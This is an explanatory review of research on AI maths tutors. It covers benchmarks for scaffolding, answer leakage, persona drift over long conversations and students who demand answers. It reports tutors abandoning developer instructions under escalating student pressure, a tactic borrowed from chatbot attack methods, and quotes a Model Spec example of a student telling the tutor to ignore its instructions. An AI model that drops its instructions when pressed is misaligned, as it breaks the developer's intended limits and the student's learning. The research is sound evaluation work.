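All four models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. Exact checking also takes a lot of work to build, since experts have to write rules for every type of problem, whereas a chat model will attempt any problem. Borchers and Shou compared models from the same period with the rule-based tutor Lynnette and found a related weakness. The models' advice hardly changed when information about the student was missing.

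Hints also test whether a model understands the student's position. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025), a model wrote hints for 1,050 situations that students had reached in a logic tutor. Experts found the hints clear and consistent, but only 75% were accurate. The hints were also weaker at explaining why the suggested step was useful. A student who follows such a hint may finish the proof without learning how to choose a step next time.

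A right answer can mislead a tutor too. Suppose a student solves 3x + 5 = 20 by multiplying 3 by 5 and subtracting the result from 20. This gives 5, the correct answer, but the same method gives 3 for 4x + 7 = 31, where x is 6. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, study this kind of failure and argue that feedback has to assess the student's reasoning as well as the answer. A tutor that asked "How did you get that?" would discover the problem.

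### When to help and when to challenge

Asking how a student got an answer is useful in that case, but it can waste the time of a student who has already explained the method three times. A tutor has to decide whether the student needs support or a harder task at that moment. *TutorMoments*, a benchmark from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests this decision using real lessons. Ai2 released a preview of it in August 2026.

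The lessons come from a US programme that offers one-to-one maths tutoring online. Ai2 published 462 transcripts, in which 173 tutors teach 198 students in grades 2 to 7. The average session lasts 54 minutes and has 384 turns.

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues turned these lessons into a test. Twenty-seven people with experience of teaching maths read 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments where the tutor chose, or should have chosen, between supporting and challenging the student. Several teachers then described each moment in their own words, covering the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked.

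Teachers decided by majority what the student needed at each moment. A student who had reached the right answer by confused reasoning might need support, for example, or one who had been getting everything right might need a push for rigour. These are matters of judgement, and where several teachers gave a view, they were unanimous about support in 68% of cases and about rigour in 63%.

The teachers also chose where to stop the transcript, just before the tutor's decision. The model being tested reads the transcript up to that point and takes over as the tutor. It writes three messages, and a simulated student, Claude Opus 4.6, replies to the first two. The simulated student sees the whole original transcript, which is meant to help it keep making the real student's mistakes. It still learned unnaturally well in trials, so the researchers score only what the tutor does.

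In one session, a student read 4/4 aloud as "four fourths". When the human tutor asked what it meant, the student only repeated "four fourths". The tutor then said that a number over itself equals 1 and went through 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. In the replay, the model asked the student to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces and say what they would have if they had all four. Both tutors helped, but the model left the student to work out the meaning.

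TutorMoments uses 260 moments that call for support and 260 that call for rigour. Another language model scores each replay, and the results give three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Appropriate scaffolding is the share of support moments in which the tutor supports the student without over-helping.
- Appropriate rigour is the share of rigour moments in which the tutor asks for harder thinking, again without over-helping.
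- Avoiding over-scaffolding is the share of all moments in which the tutor doesn't over-help.

### A plain prompt and one that explains the choice

Models do much better on TutorMoments when the prompt explains the decision they face. The plain prompt tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The "evaluation-aware" prompt describes each moment as a choice between support and rigour. It warns against helping before the student has shown a need, and against accepting a right answer when the student is ready for more.

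Macina and colleagues ran both prompts on 100 of the moments, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The table lists the plain prompt's score first.

| Model | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigour | Avoids over-helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
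| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |

With the plain prompt, all four models missed more than half of the chances to push for rigour, although three of them were already good at giving support. With the second prompt, rigour improved the most for three of the four. So these models can ask a student to justify or extend an answer, but they often don't unless the prompt tells them when to. The scores may also have improved because the second prompt largely describes the judge's criteria.

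Zhang and colleagues had tested seven models on all 520 moments and found the same pattern, though they used a different simulated student and judge, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable. GPT-5.5 responded appropriately in only 12 of the 260 rigour moments with the plain prompt, compared with 138 with the longer prompt.

A model can score high without adapting its help to the student. The scoring doesn't penalise a tutor for pushing for rigour when the student needs support, as long as the tutor also gives support. A tutor could do well on all three measures by combining a light hint with "Why does that work?" every time.

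To check for this, the researchers compared each tutor's mix of moves in the two kinds of moment. For each move, they took its share p in rigour moments and its share q in support moments, then added up p × log(p/q) over all the moves. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and rises as they differ more. The human tutors scored 0.177, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.050 with the plain prompt and 0.128 with the longer one.

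The results for two Claude models are more surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.132 to 0.345, so the longer prompt greatly increased the difference in how it treated the two situations. Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed, at 0.182 and 0.181, even though its rigour score in this study quadrupled from 0.208 to 0.831. The longer prompt seems to have improved Opus's general tutoring style without making it more responsive to the situation.

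Models also pushed for rigour, mostly by asking students to justify their answers. With the longer prompt, most of them did this 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors. Ai2 notes that the humans used more varied strategies and were much more likely to let the student work alone.

The rigour scores are the least reliable. In tests against the teachers' descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 90% of the moments when a tutor gave support, but only 55% of those when a tutor pushed for rigour. It found 68% of the moments that at least one teacher considered over-helping. Small differences between models on these measures mean little.

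### Why the human tutors scored so low

The researchers scored the original human tutors the same way, over the five turns after each cut. The table compares the tutors' scores with the range for the study's seven models.

| | Human tutors | Models, plain prompt | Models, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scaffolding | 0.458 | 0.181–0.727 | 0.712–0.896 |
| Appropriate rigour | 0.182 | 0.023–0.223 | 0.404–0.831 |
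| Avoids over-scaffolding | 0.496 | 0.173–0.598 | 0.598–0.913 |

With the longer prompt, every model beat the human tutors on every measure. Ai2 warns against concluding that these models teach better than people, mainly because the teachers who chose the moments were looking for places where the tutoring could have gone better. The test therefore contains an unusually large share of the human tutors' mistakes.

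For example, suppose a human tutor and a model each handle 80% of moments well, but make their mistakes in different places. Out of 1,000 moments, the human mishandles 200, and the teachers mark all of those plus 100 others. The human scores 33% on the marked moments, while the model still scores about 80%, even though they are equally good tutors.

The comparison is uneven in other ways too. The human tutors were trained volunteers and college students on a work-study programme, so they don't represent experienced teachers. They weren't given the scoring criteria, whereas the longer prompt effectively gives them to the models. They also spoke aloud, in sessions where the average turn was under ten words. In the few turns that count, a tutor may have had time only to ask a question, while a model can fit a hint and a request for an explanation into one message.

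The real students could also stay silent, lose interest or remain confused, whereas the simulated one learned too easily. The scores measure what tutors do, so they can't show whose students learned more.

### When a tutor should tell

The teachers who commented on these lessons criticised tutors for helping too much and for explaining too little. One student said they could do a problem without help, but the tutor took them through every step with guiding questions. The teacher objected that this kept the student from making sense of the problem and the tutor from finding out what the student understood. Guiding questions can therefore be too much help even if the tutor never states an answer.

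Another student was trying to decide which number line showed 432 − 175. The tutor asked many questions but did most of the reasoning itself, and the student seemed lost. Many of the number lines showed subtraction by adding up from the smaller number, and the teacher complained that the tutor never directly explained this. A student who doesn't know this strategy can't easily discover it from questions about individual number lines, so the tutor needed to explain it.

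GuideEval contains a similar failure. DeepSeek-V3 explained that 1 and −1 are equal to their own reciprocals, and the student replied that they were a bit confused. The model then asked for the reciprocal of a number a. This question reveals nothing, so it would pass any test for leaks, but it is more abstract and gives the confused student nothing new to work with. The student might have managed if the model had explained that the reciprocal of 4 is 1/4 and then asked for the reciprocal of 5.

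*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviews research on human tutoring which found that explanations work best after a student has got stuck. Other studies in the review found that confusion can help learning if the student resolves it, but does harm if it turns into frustration or boredom. A tutor can therefore be right to wait at first but wrong to keep waiting a few minutes later, even though the student is stuck on the same step.

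This is a problem for benchmarks that always reward withholding help. In TutorMoments, a tutor that replied "Try it yourself first" to every message would get full marks for avoiding over-help and might do well on rigour, but it would get nothing for scaffolding. A tutor that always explained everything would score badly on over-help and rigour.

*Sherpa* (2026), a project on teaching models to adapt to students, makes the criteria depend on what the student wants. If they want to know why a step is valid, the tutor has to explain the reason directly, and it fails if it only describes how to proceed. If they want to watch the tutor do one step, it has to carry out that step rather than just describe it, show the result, explain it briefly and stop before the next step.

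Under that last criterion, a tutor could subtract 5 from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20, explain why, write 3x = 15 and wait. This would be a leak if the student could have chosen the step alone, but it may be the help they need if they are really stuck. A tired student may also ask to watch a step they could do, so the tutor still has to judge whether they need it.

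## What changes as the conversation gets longer

A real tutoring session can run to hundreds of turns, but most of the tests described so far score only one to three messages from the model. Chen, Liu and Duan's 2024 claim that GPT-4 and Claude 2 reveal answers near the limit of the text they can process suggests that something goes wrong later on. But a late leak doesn't have to mean that the model's tutoring has decayed. There are three possible explanations:

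- More turns give the model more chances to slip, even if the risk in each message never changes.
- The model's hold on its instructions weakens as more text piles up after them.
- The conversation itself changes, because the student is nearer the answer or more insistent.

These problems need different remedies. Repeating the instructions might help if the model follows them less closely as the conversation goes on, but it won't remove a small risk that is present in every message.

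### More turns, more chances to slip

As in the earlier 12-message example, a small risk in each message adds up over a long conversation, even if the risk stays constant. A tutor with a 5% risk of giving away the answer in each message will do so at least once in 54% of 15-message dialogues (1 − 0.95^15). The table shows the same calculation for other risks and lengths.

| Risk in each message | 5 messages | 15 messages | 30 messages |
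|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |

The failure rate is 5% for single replies and 54% for whole dialogues, so a reader might conclude that the tutor gets worse as the conversation goes on.

The calculation assumes that every conversation is equally risky. Suppose instead that the tutor has a 10% chance of leaking the answer in each message to half of the students, and never leaks it to the other half. The average risk in the first message is still 5%, but only 40% of 15-message dialogues contain a leak. In conversations that reach message 15 without a leak, the risk in that message is just 1.9%, because most of the risky conversations have already had one. The tutor would seem to improve as conversations get longer, although its behaviour hasn't changed. To detect real decay, researchers have to report how often the model slips at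 each turn and compare similar students and problems across turns.

### A rise from 17.7% to 77.8%

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures for longer tutoring conversations. Across the models tested, "pedagogical harm" rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in dialogues. The benchmark covers the harm that AI tutors can do in maths, physics and chemistry, using 3,135 single student messages and 2,820 dialogues of five to eight turns. Three language models judge the tutor's replies by majority vote.

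This harm falls under pedagogical relationship risk, a category separate from answer leakage. It covers encouraging the student to treat the tutor as an unquestionable authority, taking decisions away from the student, and encouraging emotional attachment.

Most of the rise could come from longer dialogues having more replies in which the problem can appear, since the judges mark a dialogue as harmful if it appears at any point. A constant risk of 17.7% per reply would make 62% of five-turn dialogues and 79% of eight-turn dialogues harmful, so 77.8% is within the range expected even if replies don't get worse as the conversation continues.

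Repeated chances explain less of the result for GPT-5-mini, the only proprietary model in the study. In physics, its rate rose from 8.7% to 92.9%, while a constant 8.7% chance per turn would produce only 52% after eight turns. A likely reason for the rest is that the student's requests become harder for the tutor to handle as the conversation goes on. Hazra and colleagues borrowed a method for attacking chatbots, in which the user's messages start innocently and build up to the harmful request. In one dialogue about the price of socks, the student begins by asking for an explanation and ends by asking the tutor to do the whole problem.

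Other results in the same study show that its single messages and dialogues are different tests. Cognitive harm, the category closest to answer leakage, includes supplying the final answer or the full solution. In maths, it rose from 72.6% in single messages to 87.3% in dialogues. If every turn had carried a 72.6% risk, nearly all the dialogues would have been harmful by the fifth turn. The single messages were probably riskier than the average dialogue turn, because each one had to elicit a harmful reply immediately. Informational harm, such as made-up facts, fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. Averaged over all 11 categories, harm rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject.

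So the benchmark is good evidence that these models, most of them old and openly available, handle escalating requests badly, but it provides almost no evidence that they get worse at tutoring as a conversation gets longer.

### Scoring each turn separately

*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of repeated chances by scoring individual turns. It has 770 problems based on maths teaching videos. The model looks at images of a student's handwritten work, points out the key detail, names the next operation and carries it out. An LLM judge then scores the reply 0 or 1 on each of six criteria. One of these, solution scope control, is whether the reply sticks to the current step instead of explaining at length or giving the full answer.

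For some of the problems, the researchers added further student questions and had GPT-5 reply. Its average score for scope control fell from 0.18 in turn 2 to 0.09 in turn 3. Meanwhile, its score for finding the key mathematical insight rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91, so the model could still identify the math the problem required.

This is thin evidence of decay. The scores imply that about 30 of the 168 replies in turn 2 stayed in scope, and seven of the 82 in turn 3. Chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in twenty. The student is also likely to be closer to the end of the problem by turn 3, and when only one step is left, a tutor who does it for the student has given the full answer.

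The prompt instructs the model to carry out the next step and work out the result, so the test can't show whether a tutor keeps following an instruction to withhold answers. GPT-5's restraint also had little room to decline. It scored 0.36 for scope control in the benchmark's main single-reply test, while human experts scored 0.97 on a sample of 66 problems.

Yang and colleagues add that scope control "collapses to 0.00" when a student asks for a deeper reason behind a step. That score comes from five replies. A model that stayed in scope 15% of the time, about GPT-5's average for the other kinds of question, would fail all five in 44% of such tests.

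MMTutorBench's result could therefore reflect models following their instructions less closely as the conversation gets longer, but it could also reflect a change in what the student has left to do.

### A weaker hold on the instructions

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by asking a model the same question after a short conversation and after a long one. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues did this in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They used a system prompt to have each model play one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

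The researchers generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. Some were interviews about the character's life and tastes. Others were goal-oriented and used requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. Because the user can't become more insistent and the model has one chance at each question, any change in its answers has to come from the conversation before them.

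As the conversations went on, the models' style, their knowledge of the character's background and their consistency in the role all declined, and more so in goal-oriented conversations. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The researchers also counted word patterns that distinguished a model playing a character from the same model without one, and found 41% fewer of them by the end of the conversations.

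The models were reverting to their default behaviour long before they reached the limit on how much text they could handle. The longest conversations took up 60,000 to 110,000 tokens (word fragments), while every model could handle at least 131,000. Larger models reverted less, but even the largest reverted measurably.

This is the best evidence that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. It is worrying for tutoring because a lesson is a goal-oriented conversation and the default assistant gives answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor, which is meant to teach by asking questions but might gradually slip into direct explanations that are correct but defeat its purpose.

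They didn't test such a tutor, though, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A request for a recipe does little to prompt a model playing HAL 9000 to stay in character, whereas every message from a maths student calls for tutoring. The conversations were also longer than over 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The first test after the one with an empty history came at around round 11, by which time many students would have finished their problem.

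Researchers could easily run a tutoring version of this experiment by putting the same student message, such as "I got x + 5 = 20/3, what now?", after 2, 10 and 30 turns about earlier equations. If the tutor gave away more of the answer after 30 turns, neither the student's persistence nor the number of steps left could be the reason.

### Why personas drift

Nobody has fully explained this fading, which researchers call persona drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instructions. A 100-word system prompt makes up half of the text after 100 words of conversation, but only 1% once the total reaches 10,000 words. This is only a rough picture, because models don't give every word equal weight. Dilution can't be the full explanation, because the characters faded faster in goal-oriented conversations even when the researchers controlled for length.

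Another possibility is that a model continues the pattern of the conversation, including its own earlier replies. After 50 ordinary answers to ordinary requests, another is the natural continuation. If this is right, a model may be more likely to keep guiding a student if it starts that way, and more likely to give away answers once it has given away one.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that a model's style in a long conversation also depends on its partner. They had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model settled into a characteristic style when it debated a copy of itself. When two different models debated, each pulled the other towards its own style, though unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A student isn't a language model,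 but the result suggests that what the other party writes can change a model's behavior, as can the amount of text.

Ko and Geiping also review earlier work on drift. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other, so it doesn't always take 100 rounds to appear. Lu and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in these numbers along which models drift during long conversations, particularly when users are vulnerable or invite the model to reflect on itself. In those cases the model drifts away from the personality the developer intended, so long conversations don't always pull a model back to its default.

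### Early guesses that stick

Conversations can also go wrong when they are short. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the conversation version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the facts one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting may give three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

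Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages than when it came in one complete prompt. Rewording the prompt into pieces explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score.

Repeated chances to answer can't explain the drop either, because here they help the model. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the simulation checks every answer the model attempts and stops as soon as one is correct. The drop also doesn't build up with length, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse when the user took two turns to state the task, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference.

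Laban and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the model answering too early. It guesses the missing facts, proposes a full solution, and then relies on that solution when the user supplies the real facts. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with everything in one message and 59% with the information in pieces. Repeating all the earlier facts in every new message helped only a little, raising the score to 65%. The model had all the facts by the last message, which suggests that its earlier attempts interfered.

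Scores also varied widely on the same task. A conversation at the 90th percentile scored about 50 points higher than one at the 10th. If tutoring varies as much, two students who make the same mistake could have very different lessons with the same model.

A tutor usually has the whole problem from the start, but it gets evidence about the student in pieces. Suppose a tutor sees x + 5 = 20/3 and guesses that the student can't divide, when the student only forgot to divide the 5. If the tutor keeps that guess, it may spend the next five messages teaching division, even after the student has divided correctly.

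Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse when a document's sentences arrived two at a time, because they could translate each pair separately. Tutoring tasks that can be handled separately, such as checking whether a single algebra step is valid, may also hold up as the conversation gets longer. Working out the misconception behind three different mistakes can't be split up this way, because each new mistake can change how the tutor should interpret the others.

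This is a form of the third explanation, in which the conversation changes. Here the model changes it as well as the student, since the model's early guesses become part of the text it works from.

### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models can still do worse as a conversation gets longer, depending on the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 with a less predictable user. Over seven turns, the user twice reveals a new fact, twice changes an earlier one and twice moves on to a related task. The last turn always leads to a problem from an existing benchmark, so the researchers can compare the model's answer with its answer to the same problem in one message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

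| Model | Maths, one message | Maths, seven turns | Software, one message | Software, seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 83.0 | 80 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 86 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76 | 76 |

These models solve nearly all of the grade-school maths problems when they get each problem all at once. Over seven turns of changing requests, every model's score fell by 16 points or more, and GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2. Three of the four models lost much less in software engineering, but there were only 50 software problems, so GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is a difference of three problems.

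*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) found a similar split. Spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 percentage points across eight models. In programming, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition. GPT-4.1, the best of the models Laban and colleagues tested in 2025, scored 73% on programming tasks given in pieces. The 2026 paper suggests that developers' recent work on conversational coding may explain the improvement. If so, training models on long tutoring conversations might also improve their teaching.

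In the same paper, accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points when a user proposed a change to the task and then rejected it. Most of this loss also appeared when the proposal and the rejection were in a single message, so it comes more from the difficulty of working out what still applies than from the length of the conversation. A student who thinks aloud, writing "maybe I should divide first, no, I'll subtract", creates the same difficulty for a tutor.

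*ToolTurns* (November 2026) tests models that use software tools on an opening request and two follow-ups. For every model, most of the drop in score came at the first follow-up, and scores then stayed roughly level. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 74.7% on the opening request, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. Two follow-ups are too few to rule out a slower decline. The paper also cautions that its judge isn't given evidence from earlier requests, which may make performance on the follow-ups look worse than it is.

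None of these three benchmarks tests tutoring. The nearest evidence for tutors is the leakage test by Macina and colleagues, where Gemini 3.6 Flash gave away the answer in 6.9% of conversations of up to 22 turns. Even if decay caused every leak, it would have affected only about one conversation in 14. With a strict prompt and a cooperative student, a recent model can avoid giving away the answer for the length of a typical problem.

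## When the student asks for the answer

Real students are often less cooperative than the simulated one in that test. Some get tired of hints and write "just tell me". This request is hard for a chat model to handle well because the student is also its user, and developers train chat models to do what users ask.

AI companies deal with part of this problem by ranking instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow the product developer's instructions over the user's when the two conflict. The first version of its Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer has told the model to give a ninth-grade student hints, one step at a time, and not the solution. The student has to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres, and tells the model to ignore its instructions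 and solve the problem. The developer's message takes precedence, so the tutor should keep guiding the student, for instance by asking how to write the length if the width is w.

In practice, tutors told to withhold answers often give them up when a student deliberately presses for them, as Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*. The ranking also doesn't help when students set up the tutor themselves. If a student writes "be my tutor and don't give me the answer" and, 20 minutes later, "OK, give me the answer", both instructions come from the user. Even where the ranking is clear, it only determines whose instruction the model should follow, and the student may still have a good reason to ask.

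### Two kinds of request

Psychologists distinguish between two kinds of help-seeking. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) calls it executive when a student wants someone else to solve the problem, and instrumental when the student asks only for the amount and kind of help they need to solve it themselves. A student working on 3x + 5 = 20 who asks "What's x?" is probably seeking executive help, while one who asks "Should I get rid of the 5 or the 3 first?" is probably seeking instrumental help.

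Nelson-Le Gall argued that students who ask for help at the right time can take on harder problems than they could manage alone, contrary to an older view that asking is a sign of dependence. Students who keep working alone without success may only be putting off admitting failure. Knowing when to ask is itself a skill. In the 1976 study that introduced scaffolding, the three-year-olds needed the most help with the wooden structure but were also the most likely to ignore the tutor.

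She also accepts that some problems "undoubtedly call for executive help-seeking", and writes that the harm comes from repeatedly relying on others for more help than is needed. An executive request is therefore as hard to judge as over-help, and for the same reason. Two students might both write "show me how to do this one" when one hasn't tried and the other has divided by 3 four times, forgotten the 5 every time, and wants to see it done properly once.

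### Gaming before chat models

Students were getting answers out of teaching software long before chat models existed. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report of this to 1973, when students used teletypes (typewriters connected to a computer). He also notes that when a teacher tells students to stop, they typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, measured how this behaviour relates to learning. They watched 70 middle-school students use a computer tutor for drawing scatterplots, observing each student for 20 seconds at a time. They counted it as gaming when a student rushed through the hints to get the answer, or entered 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepted a number.

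Gaming took up only 3% of the students' time, and observers saw 17 of the 70 students do it at least once. But the more a student gamed, the lower they tended to score on the test afterwards. The correlation was −0.38, slightly stronger than the 0.32 between that score and what the student knew beforehand. Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with scores was weaker and could have been due to chance.

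The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the final test. Another 24 students, who had known equally little at the start but were never seen gaming, scored 68%. With so few students, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The study also can't show that gaming caused the low scores. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on the steps they find hardest, in which case gaming is partly a sign of being stuck. They think boredom is an unlikely reason for gaming, because the frequent gamers spent no more time than others on other off-task behaviour.

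Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, questioned whether rushing to the last hint is always gaming the system. A student who skips the vague hints may be looking for a worked example, and the last hint is the closest thing the software offers. If so, students who think about that hint should learn more than those who copy it.

They tested this with the logs of a geometry tutor. To estimate how long each student thought about the hints that contained the answer, they added two times:

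- the time between seeing the hint and entering the answer, minus the time it takes to type
- any extra time on the next step, compared with steps that followed one the student had solved without such a hint, on the assumption that the student was still thinking about the hint

Among 18 students using the ordinary version of the tutor, thinking time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain, while total time spent had a correlation of only 0.23. Among 19 students who also had to name the theorem behind each answer, the correlation for thinking time was 0.41. These groups are small, and students who think about hints may also be those who learn well from anything, although thinking time was almost unrelated to what they knew at the start. The result suggests that two students can get the same answer from the tutor in the same way and learn very different amounts from it.

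### What students do with a chatbot's guidance

Students can write anything in a chat, whereas with a hint button they have only a few ways to respond. Neagu and colleagues examined how often students follow a tutor's guidance in chats. They used nine datasets of conversations, four made for building or testing tutors and five from chatbots that real students used. They report 9,490 chats in total, but their counts for the nine datasets add up to 9,098.

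GPT-5 mini scored each exchange in two ways. The scaffolding score runs from 1, when the tutor gives the answer or the next result, to 5, when it asks one well-aimed question and leaves all the thinking to the student. The uptake score runs from +1, when the student does what the tutor asked, to −1, when they reject its approach or demand a different one. An uptake score around zero means the tutor and student share control. The table gives the averages over whole chats and the correlation between the two scores.

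| Dataset | Who is talking | Scaffolding | Uptake | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human tutors, simulated school students | 3.70 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutors, real and simulated school students | 3.97 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| QATD-2k | Human tutors, real school students | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| PATS | Simulated tutors and school students | 3.60 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| CoMTA | Tutoring chatbot, real school students | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
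| RECIPE4U | Tutoring chatbot, real university students | 2.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| StemChat | Tutoring chatbot, real university students | 2.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| StudyChat | Ordinary chatbot, real university students | 1.67 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| MathsChat | Ordinary chatbot, real university students | 1.41 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

In the first four datasets, which researchers use as benchmarks, students mostly follow the tutor. In RECIPE4U, where students revise their English writing, and StemChat, part of a self-study platform for science and engineering, uptake is less than half as high as in most of the benchmarks. Both chatbots had instructions to guide students. CoMTA is the only dataset from a real chatbot with high uptake, but its examples were selected to show a Khan Academy tutor working well.

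In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot scaffolds strongly for several turns, then reveals the answer when the student stops cooperating and explicitly demands it. Although this happens late in the conversation, the demand explains it better than the conversation's length does. Neagu and colleagues don't report how often the chatbot revealed answers this way.

Uptake can be low even when students aren't mostly demanding answers. In one example the researchers gave the judge, a chatbot asks whether the student remembers how to calculate part of a gradient in spherical coordinates, and the student asks what the gradient is in those coordinates. This scores −0.5 because it counts as the student taking the lead, though it is a reasonable request for the knowledge they're missing. A student who replies "I'm lost" scores +1, because they are following the tutor without adding any direction. The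 score therefore measures who is steering the conversation and reveals little about how hard the student is thinking.

The two ordinary chatbots score near zero partly because of how the score is defined. If a chatbot answers the question and stops, the student has no guidance to follow, and any new question the student asks counts as taking the lead.

Neagu and colleagues argue that students bypass a chatbot's guidance because they don't risk seeming rude or incapable, and because the chatbot has no authority over them. The high uptake in QATD-2k, where real students talked to human tutors, fits this idea. But the data can't separate it from two other explanations. The four datasets with the lowest uptake are also the only four with university students, who may be more used to directing their own work. Also, in the real deployments the student starts the conversation and decides what it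 is about, while in the benchmarks the tutor opens with a set question.

### How reliable the scores are

The scaffolding judge scored the better reply higher in 93.8% of 550 pairs of tutor replies from MathTutorBench's training data. Most of the other pairs were ties.

The uptake score is less reliable. Two people read 282 chats alongside the judge's scores and accepted 78.9% of the scores on average. They agreed only moderately with each other (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and seeing the judge's scores first may have made them more likely to accept those scores. They accepted over 90% of the scores for chats in which students led or overrode the tutor, but only 57% for chats in which the judge said students followed while adding ideas of their own. Many benchmark chats fall into that group, so small differences between the benchmarks mean little. The gap between about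 0.75 and about 0.33 is too large to be explained by unreliable scoring.

More scaffolding goes with only slightly more uptake. Across the three tutoring chatbots, the correlation was 0.35, so scaffolding accounts for about 12% of the variation in uptake. Part of that correlation is due to CoMTA being high on both. Uptake could also influence scaffolding, since a chatbot can easily keep asking questions while the student answers them, and is more likely to give a solution when the student insists on one. These figures don't suggest that making a tutor ask more guiding questions would do much to make students answer them.

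### Is giving in a failure?

If a tutor gives the answer to any student who insists, it differs from an ordinary chatbot only in making the student wait. Students would soon learn how long they have to insist, as they did with hint buttons. The school presumably chose a tutor because students don't always make good decisions about their own learning when they are tired and still have problems to finish. Baker and colleagues' results, with the caveats above, suggest that the students who take the shortcut most often also learn the least.

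But the tutor may not know why a student wants the answer. Neagu and colleagues describe a student who has been stuck for hours before opening the chat. To the tutor, this student's first message looks the same as one from someone who has just read the question. A guiding question could help the student who has just started but infuriate the one who has been stuck for hours. Other students are checking finished work, or need one result to get to the part they want to practise. Refusing may not protect their learning anyway, because they can easily ask an ordinary chatbot instead.

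Neagu and colleagues conclude that bypassing the guidance "is not necessarily detrimental". That is true, but their data can't show how often it is harmless, because they measured neither the students' goals nor what they learned. They cite Yang, Chen and Schneider (2025), who found that computer science students who wanted to master the material tended to ask chatbots about concepts, while those who wanted to avoid work tended to ask how to implement things. Since both kinds of student exist, a chatbot should neither always refuse to give the answer nor always give it.

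A fairer standard is whether the tutor had a reason to change its approach. A student who writes "I've tried it three ways and I keep getting 20/3 − 5" has given the tutor new information, and showing a step or even the whole solution may be good teaching. Repeating "tell me" in capital letters reveals little except frustration. By this standard, a tutor that gives in at the third demand has failed if that demand contained nothing new, even if the answer helped the student.

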